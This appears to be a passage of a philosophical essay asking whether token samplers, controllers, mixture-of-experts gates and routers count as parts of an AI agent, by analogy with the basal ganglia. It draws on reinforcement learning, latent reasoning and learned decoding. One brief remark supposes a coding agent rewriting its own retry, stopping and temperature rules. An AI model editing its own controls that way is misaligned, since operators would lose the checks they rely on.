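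The best counterpart to the basal ganglia also depends on which account of them is right. If they are a central switch, the best counterpart is the program that compares candidates. If they approve or withhold what the cortex has chosen, as in Arakawa's model, it is the permission check. If they do what ACT-R's procedural module does, it is probably the language model itself.

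## Where samplers and controllers differ from the basal ganglia

According to the revised line 3, the basal ganglia count as part of the agent because they select according to the animal's own needs and experience, in constant exchange with the rest of its brain, and have no goals of their own. Token samplers and some controllers also select, but the basal ganglia are a precedent for including them only if they have the other features too. Software that lacks those features could still be part of an AI agent for some other reason, as the retina is part of an animal.

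### Learning

Dopamine changes the strength of connections in the striatum, so a year of foraging changes how an animal's basal ganglia select actions. A standard token sampler uses the same formula and temperature in its millionth refund case as in its first, no matter how many of the earlier refunds were mistakes.

A defender can reply that the network does the learning, and that it learns from what the sampler picks. This happens during reinforcement learning, when the model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the sampling method "a core component of learning" at this stage. Keshet states that sampling plays no part in training and happens only when a finished model generates text. That is true of the earlier pre-training stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing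 text, but not of reinforcement learning.

In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt *i* gets an "advantage",

A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where *R*_i is the reward for that attempt. Suppose the refund agent tries one case four times. Once it looks up the account first, handles the case correctly and earns 1. Three times it pays immediately and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. The top half of the formula, reward minus average reward, is much like the prediction error in the standard account of dopamine.

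With a greedy sampler, all four attempts would normally be identical, so every reward would equal the mean and the network would learn nothing from the case. The sampler's temperature also affects training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base at fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, its average scores on six sets of mathematics problems were 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6%. The differences are small, but the scores of an even smaller model followed the same order.

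The network does adapt to its sampler, but that alone doesn't show that the sampler is part of the agent. A violinist's fingers also adapt to a violin, and the violin isn't part of the violinist. In an animal, the selector itself changes, and the animal keeps learning from its successes and failures, whereas most AI products stop training the network before customers use it.

### Feedback

The cortex and the basal ganglia influence each other. A token sampler also influences the network, because each token it picks goes into the context and changes what the network computes next. But the network normally can't change how the sampler picks. For example, it can't lower a temperature that is too high for careful arithmetic.

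The network can compensate for the temperature, though. Because the sampler divides the logits by the temperature, doubling the logits cancels out a doubling of the temperature. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 2, the refund agent picks "look" 51% of the time. If the network computed 4, 2 and 0 instead, the agent would pick "look" 67% of the time, the same as with the original logits at a temperature of 1. Reinforcement learning could teach a network to do this wherever precision earns rewards. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of training gradually concentrated a model's probabilities on fewer tokens.

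Scaling its logits gives a network only limited control over the sampler. Doubling the logits doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect a greedy sampler's choice. The network also has no direct information about the current temperature, so if an operator changes it after training, the network will go on compensating for the old temperature.

According to *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, signals that return from the basal ganglia to the cortex through the thalamus can change cortical activity over a broad area and can also help to train the cortex. Each sampled token has a similar broad effect on the network's activity, but it helps to train the network only during reinforcement learning.

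The feedback objection is weaker for some controllers. A coding agent allowed to edit its configuration files could rewrite the rules for retrying and stopping, and perhaps its temperature setting. Most operators probably would not allow this without checks.

### Replacement

A user can change the temperature during a run, or install a different sampler, and the network keeps working. Nobody can do this with an animal's basal ganglia, so the sampler looks more like an accessory than a part of the agent.

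Suppose surgeons could replace a tennis player's basal ganglia with a new set that had normal wiring and no history. If the experiments on rats are any guide, the player could still walk and reach for things but would lose much of a serve that took years to practise. The old set, if preserved, would still contain whatever it had contributed to that serve. Even so, most people would probably accept the new set as part of the player, as they accept a transplanted kidney, especially once the new set had begun to learn from the player's matches.

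A selector can therefore be replaceable and still be part of the agent. It is more useful to ask what the agent loses when its selector is replaced. The tennis player would lose years of learning, while the refund agent would lose only a few settings, such as a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which anyone can copy into the new sampler. The objection from replaceability is strong against a standard sampler, but mainly because the sampler has learned nothing, so it adds little to the objection from learning.

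Operators can also replace the network during a run. A router may send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one, while the controller, tools and stored notes stay the same. If easily replaced components were not part of the agent, the network in such a system would not be part of it either, and there would be a stronger case for calling the hand-written controller the agent than for calling the network the agent.

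### Standing alone

A sampler has no logits to choose from without a network, but the basal ganglia can work with very little cortex. Lampreys have very little, yet their basal ganglia have essentially the same structures as those of rodents and primates. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the basal ganglia as the main driver of learning and behaviour in such animals. It also cites studies of animals that still controlled fine movements remarkably well after losing their entire neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex in mammals.

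This comparison is unfair to the sampler, because the lamprey still has a brainstem that can produce swimming movements and senses that guide them. Basal ganglia in a dish would also have nothing to select. A closer counterpart to the lamprey would be a sampler attached to a much smaller network, which works because the same few lines of code can pick tokens for a network of any size. A part also doesn't have to be useful on its own, since even a retina can't see without a brain.

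The objection is still relevant to line 4, because in animals with little cortex the basal ganglia learn which actions lead to reward, so they contribute knowledge as well as selection. In a small language model, all of that knowledge is in the network. The lamprey's basal ganglia may therefore resemble the network more than the sampler, which fits the mapping of a language model to ACT-R's procedural module.

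### Reasoning without sampled tokens

Some models now do much of their reasoning without a sampler. If a model can reason just as well without one, the sampler may seem too dispensable to be part of the agent.

A network computes its logits from a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Every step of written reasoning requires what *The Weight of Silence* (2026) calls a "collapse", in which the hidden state is reduced to a single token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the collapse and feeds the hidden state straight back into the network. A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one.

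A related method, SoftThinking, makes the mixture explicit. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that the method feeds back an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For the refund agent at a temperature of 1, the next input would be 67% "look", 24% "ask" and 9% "escalate".

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare Coconut's original results with those of written reasoning. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA consists of logic questions that require a search through many possible connections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

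| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | No reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| ProsQA | 77.5 | 97.0 | 76.7 |

Coconut did much better at search and clearly worse at arithmetic. Zou and colleagues suggest that picking a token corrects small errors. Suppose the right logits for "look", "ask" and "escalate" are 2, 1 and 0, but an internal error turns them into 1.8, 1.1 and 0.1. A greedy sampler still picks "look", and the next step starts from exactly the same token as it would have without the error. A hidden state would carry the error forward. If *L* is the factor by which each step can magnify an existing error, then under their assumptions the expected squared error after *M* steps is

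(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

times the error that a single step adds. With *L* at 1.1, ten steps produce about 27 times the error of one. With *L* at 0.5, the total never exceeds 1.33 times.

This analysis probably exaggerates how clean the restart is. A network also reuses internal activity from earlier tokens, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that changes to this activity could flip a final answer even when the written reasoning stayed the same. The protection against small errors also depends on greedy choice, because a random draw can turn a small change in the logits into a different token. Still, besides choosing between options, the sampler can keep small errors from building up.

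*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier latent reasoning methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. Later methods have nearly closed the gap in arithmetic. The paper's system, LOTUS, inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the network over them repeatedly, refining them all in parallel. During training, each position learns to predict one token of a written solution. When the model answers a new question, no sampler picks any of these tokens.

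With a model of three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), LOTUS solved 70.0% of the GSM8K problems. The same model solved 71.5% with written reasoning and 38.3% with no reasoning. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues converted the final hidden states into tokens, the top-scoring token matched the written solution 71% of the time, so the network had computed much the same steps without a sampler choosing them.

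A system can also make random choices without a token sampler. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) presents a system that refines random noise into hidden reasoning, so that different noise leads to different thoughts. It reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that hidden reasoning allows efficient parallel computation, while written reasoning allows a kind of approximate counting that depends on random draws, so randomness may be worth keeping for some problems.

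Commercial models may be moving in the same direction. In September 2026, an anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning, and the sampler picks each token it writes.

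These results are good evidence that a model can reason without a token sampler, but weaker evidence that the sampler lies outside the agent. Desmurget and Turner's monkeys performed practised movement sequences with part of their basal ganglia output silenced, and nobody concludes that the silenced part was outside the animal. LOTUS still produces its final answer one token at a time, and the refund agent would still have to turn its scores into a definite command before it could pay anyone. If reasoning moves into hidden states, the sampler will choose only the system's output. That may make it more like the basal ganglia, which in many accounts release actions that other circuits have prepared.

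### Rules that outsiders set

The company that runs the refund agent sets its temperature, its retry limit and how much it may pay without approval. These rules serve the company's purposes, much as the radio-controlled implant served those of whoever controlled it.

The company that wrote the controller (or its supplier) also chose the network's training data and rewards. If having an outside author excluded the controller from the agent, it would exclude the network too, and no agent would be left. Similarly, a parent can teach a child to count to ten before answering an insult, and the rule can become the child's own.

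It is more useful to distinguish between making a component and continuing to steer it. A programmer who writes a retry rule and then leaves it alone is much like the parent. A payment limit that a manager changes every morning to suit the company's cash flow is more like the radio implant. A request for human approval is the clearest case of outside control, because a person with separate goals makes the final decision, even if the code that sends the request is part of the agent.

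This reply works better for samplers than for controllers. A temperature setting rarely favours the company over the customer or the agent's task. A payment limit can block the action the network rated highest, and operators often add such rules because they don't trust the network to make the decision.

### Whether there is an agent to be part of

A more basic objection is that an AI system built on a language model isn't an agent, so asking what counts as part of the agent makes no sense. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models do not meet three conditions for autonomous agency. The individuality condition requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and in doing so to separate itself from its surroundings. The normativity condition requires its goals to arise from what it needs to keep going. The last condition requires the system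 to be the source of its interactions with the world, rather than only react to it.

Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds its membrane and keeps the whole system running, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly. People, by contrast, build a language model and keep it running, and Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model's own activity neither produces it nor even directly affects it. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text, the network's operations, the hardware or something else. They accept that additions such as memory, planning and tools help language models meet the last condition in part.

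Reinforcement learning partly answers the individuality objection. During training, the network's outputs lead to changes in its weights, so its activity affects what it becomes. A deployed agent that stores notes for later runs also changes itself a little. But engineers start the training, choose the rewards and pay for the electricity, so the agent does not keep itself running. These examples therefore weaken one of Barandiaran and Almendros's reasons, but they do not show that any current system meets their condition.

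A defender could instead use a less demanding concept of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that language models comfortably count as agents if having a mind consists of processing information about the world. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know which components produce a refund decision. But the word "agent" may then mean different things in lines 2 and 5. If an animal is an agent because it sustains itself, and software is an agent because it processes information, a reason for counting something as part of the animal may not apply to the software.

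Their view also affects line 3. If individuality comes from metabolism, the basal ganglia belong to the animal for the same reason the kidneys do, regardless of their role in selection. But Barandiaran and Almendros think that individuality can also come from a network of habits that sustains itself as the animal acts on them. In that case, the basal ganglia could belong to the agent partly because they help form and maintain habits. A fixed sampler maintains no habits, though a network that keeps learning from sampled actions might.

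### Samplers that learn

Several of these objections depend on the sampler being fixed, but some newer samplers are not. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDeco, which adds two small networks, or "heads", to existing language models. Before each token, one head predicts a temperature from the model's hidden state, and the other predicts a top-p value from the hidden state and that temperature. The sampler then picks a token using these settings. AutoDeco adds only 1% to 2% to generation time.

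Training the top-p head is difficult because ordinary top-p sampling has a sharp cut-off. A tiny change in *p* usually keeps the same tokens, so the head gets no information about which way to adjust. During training, AutoDeco therefore replaces the cut-off with a gradual one. It multiplies the probability of each token by

exp(−30 × max(0, c − p))

where *c* is the total probability of that token and all the more probable ones. If *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.95, the token keeps about 22% of its weight instead of dropping out. The heads then learn from solutions that the models themselves had generated, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

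AutoDeco raised four models' average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points over plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Its scores came within a point of those from the best fixed settings, which the researchers had found by trying many values on the test itself. After some extra training, a request for less varied answers lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61. But a request for no randomness lowered it only modestly, though it should have fallen almost to zero.

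AutoDeco answers the feedback objection fairly directly, because the network's state determines how the sampler picks tokens. It answers the learning objection less completely, because the network can't adapt to the new heads. Zhou and colleagues went further by training both the network and a small head that decides before each token whether to change the temperature and, if so, to what value. If an attempt succeeds, the same advantage strengthens both the temperature and token choices that led to it. They update the network and the head in turn, holding the other fixed, so that neither has to learn while the other is changing.

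With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.9% on the six sets of problems, compared with 39.7% for the best alternative. The head learned to raise the temperature during uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower it for calculations and final answers. Of the samplers described here, this one most resembles the basal ganglia, because past successes and failures shape how it selects.

It is less clear that any sampler responds to an agent's needs. The closest example may be the learned sampler in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026), which takes into account how many tokens the model has left. This is a little like an animal that forages differently when its energy is low. But an operator sets the token budget, and when it runs out, the agent fails the task without being harmed.

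*Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) describes a sampler that learns to adjust temperature and top-p to produce better summaries while the language model stays fixed. The sampler's choices change the text, and so the model's next state, which then affects the sampler's next choice. The paper notes that training depends heavily on how well the reward measures quality, and people choose that reward. A learned sampler can therefore have two-way connections with the model and its own history, but still be trained to meet other people's idea of a good summary. The language model is also trained toward goals that people chose, so this is no reason to count the model as part of the agent and exclude the sampler.

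The basal ganglia combine parts that learn, mainly in the striatum, with output neurons that may not. Similarly, the sampler's settings are learned, but the code that makes the draw is unchanged. One could exclude the draw from the agent's selector for that reason, but if the whole circuit counts as the animal's selector, it seems reasonable to count the heads and the draw together as the agent's.

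### The gate inside a mixture-of-experts network

Engineers already count one kind of learned selector, the gate in a mixture-of-experts network, as part of a language model. Some layers of such a network contain many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, the gate scores all the experts and sends the token's hidden state to the few with the highest scores. If it chooses two experts and weights them 0.75 and 0.25, the layer combines their outputs in those proportions. The other experts don't run for that token, which saves computation.

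Like the gate in a mixture-of-experts model, a greedy sampler scores the options and takes the highest. Yet people often treat the sampler as separate from the network, while they rarely ask whether the gate is part of it. Two of the models in the AutoDeco tests were mixtures of experts, so each system contained a gate, two added heads and an ordinary random draw.

Engineers count a mixture-of-experts gate as part of the network, but selection doesn't seem to be the reason, since they also count the layers that turn tokens into vectors, which select nothing. The gate counts because it has learned weights, trains together with the experts and works in the middle of the network's computation. A defender of line 3 might cite the gate as a second precedent, from software, but it gives hardly any support to the original version. It gives some support to the revised version, which combines selection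 with learning and close connection.

The gate in a mixture-of-experts model is also a poor example of action selection. It selects experts before they have computed anything for the current token, so it chooses how to process the token, much as a router chooses between models. By design, the outputs of several experts can be blended, which would be a fault in action selection. Engineers evidently have no general objection to counting a selector as an internal component, but we can't infer from this that a sampler or controller should count as part of an agent, because being part of a network isn't the same as being part of an agent.

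### Six selectors compared

None of the software selectors is living tissue, but they differ greatly on the other grounds. In particular, how much an agent depends on a selector often doesn't match whether the selector learns. An agent can't act without its hand-written loop, even though the loop learns nothing. A learned sampler has its own learning history, but an operator could replace its settings with a fixed temperature and lose only a few points of accuracy.

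| Case | Two-way connection | Learning from success and failure | Sensitivity to needs and goals | What happens if it fails | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random sampler | Partial: tokens return to the network, which can't change the settings | None | Only through the logits | The agent can't produce text | Among tokens |
| Greedy choice | Partial, as above | None | Only through the logits | The agent can't produce text | Among tokens, always the top one |
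| Learned sampler | Yes | During training | Limited, such as to a token budget | Fixed settings can take over | Among tokens |
| Mixture-of-experts gate | Yes | During training, with the rest of the network | Only through the hidden state | The network's output probably becomes much worse | Among experts |
| Hand-written loop | Partial: results return to the network, which usually can't change the rules | None | Only as far as its rules allow | The agent can't use tools | Only if it compares proposed actions |
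| Trained router | Partial: replies become part of the conversation it reads | Yes, for instance from users' choices of model | Mainly to the user's request | A default model can answer | Among models |
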